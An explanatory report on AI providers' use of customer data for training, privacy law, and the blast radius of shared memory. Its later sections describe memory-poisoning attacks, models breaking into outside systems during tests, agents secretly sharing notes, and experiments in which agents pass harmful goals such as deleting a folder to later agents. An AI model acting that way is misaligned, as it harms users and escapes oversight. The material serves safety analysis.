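| Subject | Before 17 May 2024 | After the dispute | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative models | No separate promise | Slack does not develop them with customer data | Slack will not train them on customer data without opt-in consent |
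| Models shared by all customers | Cannot learn, memorise or reproduce customer data | The same | Cannot reproduce customer data |
| Search ranking | Does not learn from the text of searches or results | The same | Cannot reproduce searches or results |
| Access to content during development | Slack has none | The same | Slack's employees have none |
| Opting out of global models | By email | By email | By email |

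The first change addressed customers' main fear. The later changes are easier to miss, and some weaken the promise. A model can learn from a sentence without being able to repeat it, so the 2026 wording would permit training that the 2024 wording ruled out. That doesn't show that Slack has started such training. Slack says in its *AI Principles*, also from 2026, that it never uses customer data to train large language models.

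The contract has changed much less. In the terms of 17 April 2024, a month before the dispute, customers instruct Salesforce, Slack's owner, to process their data "to train models" for services that they can use. The terms of 27 February 2026 include the same instruction. In both versions, Salesforce owns the "aggregated machine learning results", so a customer that leaves has no claim to what the global models learned from its data.

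On its current help page, Slack describes a narrower use of customer data than its contract allows. It lists its predictive features and states that it trains the global models behind them only on information about usage and workspaces, not on customer data. Yet in the 2026 principles, Slack says it analyses messages and files to develop predictive models. The two statements may be compatible if Slack's software reads messages only to calculate numbers and Slack trains the models on those numbers. A customer that needs certainty should still opt out or negotiate a narrower contract, because the help page describes only what Slack does now.

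### Personal and business accounts at other providers

Most large AI providers train on data from personal accounts unless the user objects, and exclude data from business accounts unless the customer agrees. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* applies this rule to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Anthropic publishes two pages titled *Is my data used for model training?*, one for personal accounts and one for business accounts. The dates in the table show when each set of terms applied.

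| Provider and date | Personal accounts | Business accounts | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Trains unless the user opts out in settings or the privacy portal | No training unless the organisation opts in | A rating can send the whole conversation to training, even after a personal user has opted out |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Trains if the user's setting allows it | No training by default | The whole rated conversation may be used for training, on both kinds of account |
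| Google Gemini, 2025 | Trains while the user's activity setting is on, as it is by default for adults | No training outside the customer's organisation without permission | Submitted feedback may be used even with the setting off |
| Microsoft Copilot, 2025 | Trains in many countries unless the user opts out | No training of foundation models | Ratings in Microsoft 365 Copilot go to the product team |
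| GitHub Copilot, April 2026 | Trains unless the user opts out | No training on Business or Enterprise data | GitHub keeps business customers' feedback for as long as it needs it |

Two of these companies began training on personal accounts by default, or something close to it, in roughly the past 15 months. Anthropic previously trained on consumer chats only if users chose to contribute them. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training. Anthropic calls this a choice, while *Anthropic da un giro en la privacidad*, from the Open University of Catalonia (UOC), describes it as training by default. Both descriptions have some basis, because users had to answer but the switch in the pop-up was already on. GitHub made a similar change for individual Copilot users on 24 April 2026.

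Google has moved the other way with its search services. Earlier in 2026, it made AI training a condition of keeping a search history, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google AI Training Opt-Out for Search History* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. On 30 November, Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) announced a setting that lets users keep their history while opting out of training. The setting covers Search, Maps and Shopping, and applies only to future activity. OpenAI's opt-out also covers only new conversations.

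Retention periods differ even more than training defaults. OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it has already unlinked the chat from the account or has a security or legal reason to keep it. Anthropic keeps personal chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. In 2025, Google and Microsoft kept conversations with their personal assistants for 18 months by default, though Google could keep for up to three years any that its reviewers had read.

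Business customers usually have more control over how long providers keep their data. OpenAI lets Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers set the period, and Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 let administrators set it. GitHub's 2025 terms for business customers barred it from keeping prompts from chat and code completion in the editor, but let it keep other prompts for 28 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a retention period of 30 days for data sent through its API, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons.

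In 2026, safety monitoring reduced customers' control over data retention for Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and later models in that line, including for business customers, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Some eligible customers can still have zero retention for a limited time. Anthropic is meanwhile introducing a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls.

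OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previews a different method, in which software looks for misuse across related requests without keeping customers' content. The software sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

### What "we do not train on your data" leaves open

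A promise not to train on a customer's data usually covers the text people type and the answers they receive, but it may not cover statistics about how they use the service. Slack makes this distinction on its help page, and its global models learn from usage information. Click counts are much less revealing than messages, but they can show that a company has doubled its support staff or stopped using a product.

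Safety systems are another exception. If Anthropic's software flags a personal chat, the company may use it to train the models that detect misuse, even if the user has refused ordinary training. Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. This is also pooled learning, since the detection models protect everyone. It is well justified because a fraud attempted against one customer will probably be attempted against others.

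Ratings are an exception that may surprise business customers. If Dana uses Claude under her company's business contract and gives a thumbs-down to an answer that mentions Mr Lindqvist, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic removes the link to Dana's account before using the feedback, but that alone does not remove Mr Lindqvist's name from the text. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied it into the chat.

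An administrator can prevent this by turning off ratings for the whole organisation. On OpenAI's API, feedback sharing is off by default, and a developer's thumbs-down can send a conversation only after an account owner enables it. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* used ratings, so a provider that excludes all other customer data still needs to filter them.

Finally, the promise barely addresses learning inside the tenant. OpenAI states that a customer's custom models are not shared with anyone else, and Microsoft made the same commitment for Copilot Tuning. Within a company, though, a colleague's assistant may still have information meant for only one team. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, ask who can read an assistant's memories and whether a colleague could add an entry about someone without their knowledge. Contracts between providers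 and employers rarely cover such questions, so employers need their own rules.

### Who gains from pooling, and who objects

Slack defends pooling by arguing that its models serve everyone better when more customers contribute. It says that one customer leaving makes little difference, but that the models get worse as more leave. This is plausible, and small customers would probably lose the most without pooling, since a shop with eight employees makes too few searches to train a good ranking model of its own. But Slack has published no figures showing how much worse the models would become.

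Slack's opt-out also creates a free-rider problem. A company that opts out keeps nearly all the benefit and contributes nothing, so each company has a reason to leave even if all of them want the data pool to continue. Including everyone by default avoids this, but it relies on many customers never noticing that they can opt out.

Anthropic argues that consumers' conversations improve its models' coding and reasoning and make its safety systems less likely to flag harmless chats. Antonio Pita, a computing professor at UOC, agrees that real cases could produce faster and more accurate models. He adds that Anthropic would have been at a competitive disadvantage without such data, but warns that privacy-conscious users may see the change as a retreat from its principles.

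The first argument against pooling customers' data is confidentiality. The Freedom of the Press Foundation criticised Slack for requiring organisations to opt out if they didn't want it to mine their messages. For a newsroom, even a small chance that a shared model reveals a source may outweigh the benefit of improved features such as emoji suggestions.

A second objection is that competitors can gain from one another's data even when names are removed. Suppose the retailer spends a year learning which refund offers persuade angry customers to stay. A shared assistant could learn the same thing from the retailer's conversations and then help a rival furniture shop. No personal data would leak, but the retailer would lose its advantage.

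Salesforce accepts this objection when other companies pool customer data. On 29 May 2025 it changed Slack's rules for outside developers, according to Tech Trenches' *Salesforce Locked Slack for Privacy, Then Opened It for a Partner*. Developers may no longer train large language models on data obtained through Slack's API, or use one organisation's data to benefit another. A consultant quoted in the article called this "pulling up the ladder", because Salesforce's own AI could still read the same messages. The stronger evidence of a double standard is Slack's customer contract, which allows Salesforce to learn across customers in ways that it forbids to developers. Tech Trenches treats the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Tag in Slack in June 2026 as proof of a double standard, which overstates the case because Claude Tag's memory stays within the workspace and so doesn't pool lessons across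 companies.

Both arguments depend on which data the provider pools. A count of how often people accept a suggested emoji has almost no competitive value, whereas records of a year of refund negotiations have a great deal. If the provider offers only a single opt-out for all "global models", a customer has to share both kinds of data or neither.

### EU data protection: who decides the purpose?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, separates the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When Mr Lindqvist asks for a refund, the retailer is the controller and the assistant's provider is its processor. The provider may use his details only on the retailer's documented instructions.

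If the provider uses the same details to improve a model for all its customers, it is pursuing a purpose of its own. Under Article 28, a processor that decides purposes and means for itself counts as a controller for that use. The provider then needs its own legal basis. It must also inform the people concerned, most of whom have never heard of it, and deal with their objections and deletion requests.

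Slack's contract seems designed to avoid this result by making training part of the customer's instructions. That may not be enough, because European regulators look at who really makes the decisions, and a standard clause that every customer has to accept is weak evidence that the customers chose the purpose. If the clause does work, the retailer, rather than the provider, would have to justify using Mr Lindqvist's data to improve a service for other companies.

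The GDPR also directly bars an organisation from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for, unless it has consent or a specific law allows it. To judge compatibility, the organisation has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is, what the consequences could be and what safeguards exist. Using refund messages to fix the refund assistant is closely linked to the original purpose, much more so than using them to train a general model that writes poems and code.

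Truly anonymous data falls outside these rules, which helps a provider that pools only aggregate counts. But in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting or obtaining that data from it is insignificant. The Board added that regulators can order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, in serious cases, the model itself.

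Separate learning simplifies the roles. If the retailer asks the provider to tune an adapter on the retailer's own refund letters for its own staff, the retailer sets the purpose and the provider can remain a processor. The retailer still has to check that it may use its customers' data this way.

### The AI Act: systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act addresses continued learning in Article 15, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (a "feedback loop"). For example, a hiring tool might rank one university's graduates highly, employers might then interview more of them, and the tool might learn from those interviews that the university produces better candidates.

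The same article requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Under Article 43, a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment of the system, but changes from continued learning do not count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. A provider could therefore plan regular retraining within stated limits, but would find it harder to justify retraining without specifying in advance what the model might learn.

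These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 15 would not normally cover Dana's refund assistant or a coding model like Composer, even though both can develop feedback loops.

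Per-user learning makes this kind of regulation harder to apply. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) warns that if models change with each person's use, there could be at least as many models as users, and an audit done before release would soon be out of date for all of them. He gives the example of an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually makes a model discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change, but the developer, who understands the risk far better, no longer controls the model.

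His concern about responsibility applies less to pooled training. Cursor's users influenced Composer, but Cursor controlled its training and release. A regulator would know whom to hold responsible and would have one model to inspect, though that model would change often.

### Broken promises and deleted models in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so a provider's promises matter more there. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In January 2024, its staff warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their promises about customers' data, including promises not to use it secretly to train or update models. They added that the FTC could require a company to delete models built on data it had obtained unlawfully.

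A month later, FTC staff warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it adopts looser data practices, such as using data for AI training, and tells people only through a quiet, retroactive amendment to its terms. These posts are non-binding guidance, but they suggest why a pop-up and a deadline, like Anthropic's in 2025, are safer for a provider than an unannounced edit to a privacy page. Applying the new terms only to new or resumed chats, as Anthropic did, also reduces the risk.

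The FTC has ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which made a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures, so it could not keep what it had gained from the pictures.

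For a multi-tenant service, the effect of such an order would depend on where the provider stored what it learned. If the provider broke its promise to the retailer and trained a separate adapter on the retailer's data, deleting the adapter would affect only the retailer. If it had instead used the data to train a model shared by all its tenants, the hotel group and the electricity supplier could lose that model too.

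## How far damage spreads and how it is undone

When tenants share a model, an order to delete it can hurt all of them, and so can an ordinary mistake. Suppose the provider of Dana's assistant now has 1,000 tenants with 50 users each. A wrong refund rule can reach 1 user if the assistant saves it in Dana's own store, 50 if it saves it in the retailer's store, and 50,000 if it saves it in a global store that every tenant reads from. These are upper limits because the rule doesn't affect users who never ask about refunds.

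### Average harm and worst-case harm

A narrow scope doesn't by itself reduce the average number of people harmed. Suppose every store has the same probability *p* of failing in a given month, independently of the others, and a failure harms everyone who uses that store. With one store per user, the average number harmed is 50,000 × *p* × 1. With one per tenant it is 1,000 × *p* × 50, and with a single global store it is 1 × *p* × 50,000. All three equal 50,000*p*. The table uses *p* = 0.001.

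| Stores | Average number of users harmed per month | Chance of harming anyone | Chance of harming everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per user | 50 | Almost 100% | Practically zero |
| One per tenant | 50 | 63% | Practically zero |
| One for all tenants | 50 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The global store would fail about once in 83 years, but would then harm 50,000 people. The average is often a poor guide to that damage because each wrong refund can cost more when there are many of them, since support staff can correct 50 refunds by hand but not 50,000.

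Using the same *p* for every store also favours the global one, which has 50,000 people writing to it. If each person is equally likely to write a bad entry, every design gets the same number of bad entries, but the global store can show each of them to everyone. However, a provider can afford to have someone review one global store, but not 50,000 private ones.

Attackers make the difference larger. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, the service has about 50 attackers. With perfectly separated per-user stores, each attacker can harm only their own store. With tenant stores, the attackers would be spread over about 49 tenants and could reach about 2,400 users. With a global store, any one of them could reach all 50,000 users.

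Suppose a filter stops each attacker with 99 per cent probability. The chance that at least one of the 50 attackers gets a bad entry into the global store is still 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, so they reach about 20,000 users on average. With tenant stores and the same filter, they reach about 25 on average. Clipping each person's influence on shared weights, as Google does with its keyboard, also reduces this risk.

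### Causes that separate stores share

Separate stores rarely fail independently, because they still share a base model, the code that writes memories and much of the outside content that assistants read. Chen and colleagues, who tested attacks on agent memory in MemSecBench, give the example of a payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. If the memory system saves it without the date, a temporary rule becomes permanent. Code with that fault would make the same mistake in every store, and so could a base model that tends to leave out dates. The altered help page described earlier is a shared outside source.

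Even a rare shared cause of failure makes it much more likely that many tenants fail at once. If each of 1,000 tenants' stores has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given month and the failures are independent, the chance that two particular stores both fail that month is one in a million, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is practically zero. If a tenth of each store's failures come from a cause that affects every store at once, both chances rise to about one in 10,000.

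Experience with other software suggests that failures often have common causes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Other researchers repeated it with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and also found substantial shared failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even models from different developers may share weaknesses. A provider that uses one model to write memories and another to check them therefore can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail, especially if they are versions of the same model.

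### Releasing an update in stages

The number of people a faulty update harms also depends on how many receive it before someone notices. In a staged release, the provider gives the update to a small group first and compares that group with everyone else. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide to running reliable services, gives the example of an update that breaks 20 per cent of the requests it handles. If only 5 per cent of traffic goes to the new version, the overall error rate is 1 per cent.

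In the worked example, the first stage of an update reaches 5 per cent of users, which is 2,500 users across 50 tenants. Suppose 1 per cent of users with a faulty update complain each day, the provider needs 50 complaints to recognise the fault, and withdrawing the update then takes a day, about as long as OpenAI needed with GPT-4o. A user-day is one user with the faulty update for one day.

| | Everyone at once | 5% first |
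|---|---|---|
| Users with the update | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| Time until 50 complaints | 2.4 hours | 2 days |
| Exposure before 50 complaints | 5,000 user-days | 5,000 user-days |
| Exposure during withdrawal | 50,000 user-days | 2,500 user-days |
| Total | 55,000 user-days | 7,500 user-days |

Complaints arrive 20 times more slowly in the small group, so both releases cause the same exposure before the provider recognises the fault. The staged release causes less exposure overall because far fewer people have the update while the provider withdraws it. Comparing the small group directly with users on the old version might also reveal the fault sooner.

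But the first stage has to last long enough for complaints to accumulate. After five hours, the time Cursor needs for one training cycle, the provider would have only about five. Google acknowledges that frequent releases conflict with a long first stage, and says that a service with 20 releases a day needs a much shorter one than a service with weekly releases.

Testing on the first group can also miss a problem that affects few tenants. If an update is wrong for only ten of the 1,000 tenants, a random group of 50 includes none of them about 60 per cent of the time. Staging also doesn't help if the provider measures the wrong thing, as happened when GPT-4o's test users liked its flattery.

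Shared memory adds a problem that ordinary software may not have. If assistants in the first group write to a store that everyone reads, their mistakes can reach the other 47,500 users before those users get the update. The provider therefore has to keep the first group's new entries separate until the test ends.

### One global fault and many scattered ones

An outage at Cloudflare (2025), which carries and protects traffic for many websites, shows what can happen without staging. Its bot-detection software uses a machine-learning model and a file that lists the traits the model should consider. Cloudflare refreshed this file every few minutes and sent it to its whole network to react quickly to new attacks. On 18 November 2025, a database change filled the file with duplicates, which pushed it past a limit of 200 traits and crashed software that handled customers' traffic.

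The first errors appeared at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later. But engineers took about two hours to be confident that the file was responsible. At first, only part of the database had changed, so good and bad files alternated. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. Once they knew the cause, they fixed the problem simply by sending an old file to the whole network, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

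In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it now releases such files gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. If its software can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and updates free customers first, which limits the damage but exposes them to more of the risk. A provider of AI memory could copy most of this, but a wrong refund rule looks much like a correct one, so software can't reject it as easily as an unreadable file.

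Faults that affect few people can last far longer. On 5 August 2025, a bug began affecting about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic explains that a later change in how it distributed traffic made the problem worse for some users while others saw normal performance, so users' reports conflicted. In its worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 per cent of requests, according to InfoQ (2025). Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records that it lasted until 4 September.

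In spring 2026, three changes to Anthropic's coding agent affected different groups of users at different times. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company began investigating in early March, but neither staff use nor tests reproduced the problems at first. It resolved the last one on 20 April. None of these faults came from learning, but mistakes in separately learned stores would also affect small groups at different times, and would probably be at least as hard to detect.

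Suppose the example service has 1,000 tenants, whose users normally complain about 2 per cent of answers, and a bad entry raises this to 4 per cent for one tenant. The overall rate rises only to 2.002 per cent, which nobody would notice. The provider could count complaints for each tenant instead. If the affected tenant's 50 users ask 500 questions a day, its daily complaints rise from about 10 to about 20. But on an average day, about three unaffected tenants will also reach 20 by chance. A private user who asks ten questions a day normally complains once every five days, so a change in that user's complaints is very weak evidence of a fault.

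Slow detection can outweigh the benefit of a narrow scope. With *p* = 0.001, every design harms an average of 50 users a month. If the provider fixes a global fault in one day but takes 30 days to find a private one, average exposure is 50 user-days with the global store and 1,500 with private stores.

### Rolling back and deleting memories

A provider can undo a global fault by restoring one earlier version of the store or model, but it also loses every good lesson learned since. At Cursor's fastest pace, a fault discovered after two weeks could be 67 versions old. Separate stores may each have gone wrong on a different day, so the provider has to choose a version for each.

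Deleting only the bad entry keeps the good lessons, but it is hard to do reliably. Chen and colleagues poisoned agents' memories and asked the agents to repair them, without naming the bad entry. The agents removed or neutralised it in 86.3 per cent of cases, but also kept all the required good memories in only 56.1 per cent. At those rates, if 1,000 tenants made the same repair, about 137 would still have the bad rule and another 302 would have lost something useful. Results ranged from 21 to 93 per cent depending on the model, agent program and memory system. Systems that resisted attack well were not necessarily easy to repair.

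The provider also has to find the bad entries. *memorywire* reports a test of seven repair methods on a store with 30 poisoned entries. The score, out of 1, combined how much poison a method removed, how much useful memory it kept and whether the poison came back. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while software that looks for suspicious content scored 0.036. This is a good reason to record where every entry came from. *MemAudit* (2026) instead starts from a harmful answer and looks for the memories that caused it, along with any that look out of place. Removing the memories it ranked as most suspicious made later attacks substantially less successful.

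Copies are another obstacle. In one test described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a language model wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 conversational turns. Deleting the original message leaves those derived memories in place. One version of the memory system mem0 wrote the text of a deleted memory into its history table. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests for such copies by giving an agent a secret code, letting it write a summary and then deleting the original record. The agent may still be able to read the code in the summary. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), many systems only make old memories less likely to appear in a search instead of deleting them.

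Some systems keep an outdated entry and mark it invalid, which preserves a history for auditors. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five such systems by replacing one company policy with another, and none enforced the change in every case. Graphiti returned both policies by default, and mem0 did so with one setting changed. Both systems ranked the old policy first in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. If the retailer lowered its refund limit from £500 to £200, an assistant using such a system might still pay refunds of £500. Shen and colleagues built a check that stops entries it can identify as invalid from reaching the agent.

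### Removing a lesson from weights

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The recovered postcodes described earlier support this, and Hu and colleagues think these results understate the problem because their recovery method was simple. They also point out that some unlearning methods change only the prompt or the way the model chooses words, so the original weights still contain the information.

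Recovering unlearned information doesn't always require access to a model's internal scores. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass the standard unlearning tests and still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role, either of which an ordinary customer could do. For a serious leak, deleting an adapter or restoring an earlier checkpoint is therefore still safer than unlearning.

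### Testing systems that keep learning

A provider can test one shared model before each update and apply the results to everyone, but the next update makes those results less reliable. In an example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a coding assistant refuses risky requests when evaluators test it. After release, users occasionally object to its refusals, some for legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often, even without an attack.

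With separate models, the number of tests grows quickly. Suppose a full test costs $100. A shared model that changes every five hours needs 144 tests in a 30-day month, which cost $14,400. If each of 1,000 tenants has a model that changes weekly, testing every version costs about $430,000 a month. Testing a different model for each of 50,000 users every day would cost $150 million a month.

Testing a sample of tenants takes much less work than testing every tenant, but it mainly finds common faults. If a fault affects 50 of 1,000 tenants, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to 6 per cent if only one tenant has the fault.

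Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every change is infeasible when systems change often and differently for each user. They propose running a system through many simulated histories before release to learn which kinds of use lead to bad behaviour. Monitors would then predict how each live copy's behaviour will change. For the refund assistant, a provider could simulate six months with impatient customers and check whether it starts approving refunds too easily. They acknowledge that such predictions may have fundamental limits.

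The Oxford proposals are more direct. A provider could limit how far a model may drift from the tested version, log what the model learns, and retest it automatically if it drifts too far. None of these methods is fully developed. A model that learns from its tests might also learn to pass them rather than to be safe, but the provider can avoid that by testing a copy and then discarding the copy.

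Even a fixed model can behave in ways that are not found in testing. After Claude Mythos 5 and other models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Developers have not yet solved this problem for fixed models, and continued learning adds to it.

### Could a model spread its own goals?

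A bad entry could also come from the model itself. A model is misaligned if it pursues a goal that its operator or user did not ask for and would not endorse. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that long-term memory could turn a model that is safe at release, or only occasionally deceptive, into one that is consistently misaligned. The AI safety organisation develops the argument in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. It depends on five premises:

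1. A model that normally behaves well adopts an unwanted goal in a rare situation that tests did not cover.
2. That copy of the model puts the goal where other copies will meet it, such as a shared memory or, in future, training data for shared weights.
3. Other copies adopt the goal and act on it.
4. Long-term goals spread more than others, because a copy that has one gains from recruiting more copies to pursue it.
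5. The goal spreads widely before the developer stops it.

There is little evidence that well-behaved models adopt such goals by themselves. Redwood Research suspects that very ambitious real-world tasks could cause this, and cites a period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. That episode suggests that an odd trait can spread through text a model reads online, but it isn't evidence of a hidden long-term plan.

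The evidence that one agent can pass a goal to another is much better. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 20 scenarios. In one scenario, a prompt led an agent to believe that it should delete a folder, but the agent lacked the necessary tool and left a note in memory. A later agent with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task read the note and deleted the folder, which held the only copy of the team's operating instructions.

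Goals passed on in this way led to the harmful action in 58 per cent of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal. When the prompt described only what the agent valued, the figure was 18 per cent, and every model took the harmful action in at least one scenario. Some goals survived 100 unrelated sessions. Having another model review the memories helped but did not stop the spread, and without the memory tool, agents often left notes in ordinary files.

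The 18 per cent figure is more informative, because some of the other prompts suggested carrying the goal into later sessions. But the researchers had made the first agent misaligned on purpose, so neither figure measures how often this would happen naturally. Das and colleagues also point to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents in separate test runs had left one another notes on an internal system that nobody had intended as shared memory. They were looking for solutions to their tasks rather than lasting power, but the incident shows that separate copies can find a way to share what they learn.

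Experiments on persuasion give some reason to doubt that harmful goals would spread especially well. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six a belief and a drive to spread it, using wording refined over many rounds. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. The warning might work less well against a note in an agent's own memory that looks like ordinary advice.

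Another objection is that training puts far more pressure on a model than saved notes do, so if training did not produce a desire for power, a few months of notes probably won't. That argument is less reassuring if the developer worked hard to suppress such goals in training and does nothing comparable after release.

Whether a developer would notice in time depends on how capable the model is. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos has a section on limits to this kind of spread. According to Redwood Research's summary, a key reason for reassurance is that Mythos is not good enough at carrying out long plans in secret. Redwood largely agrees and thinks consistent misalignment of this kind is still quite unlikely, but it expects that reason to stop applying soon. It also argues that a lack of earlier cases is weak evidence about a more capable model.

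In the example service, a goal saved in a private store would affect only that user's later sessions, while one saved in a global store could reach all 50,000 users. Separate stores help less if the goal comes from a weakness in the base model, because copies serving different tenants could adopt the same goal in similar situations without reading one another's notes.
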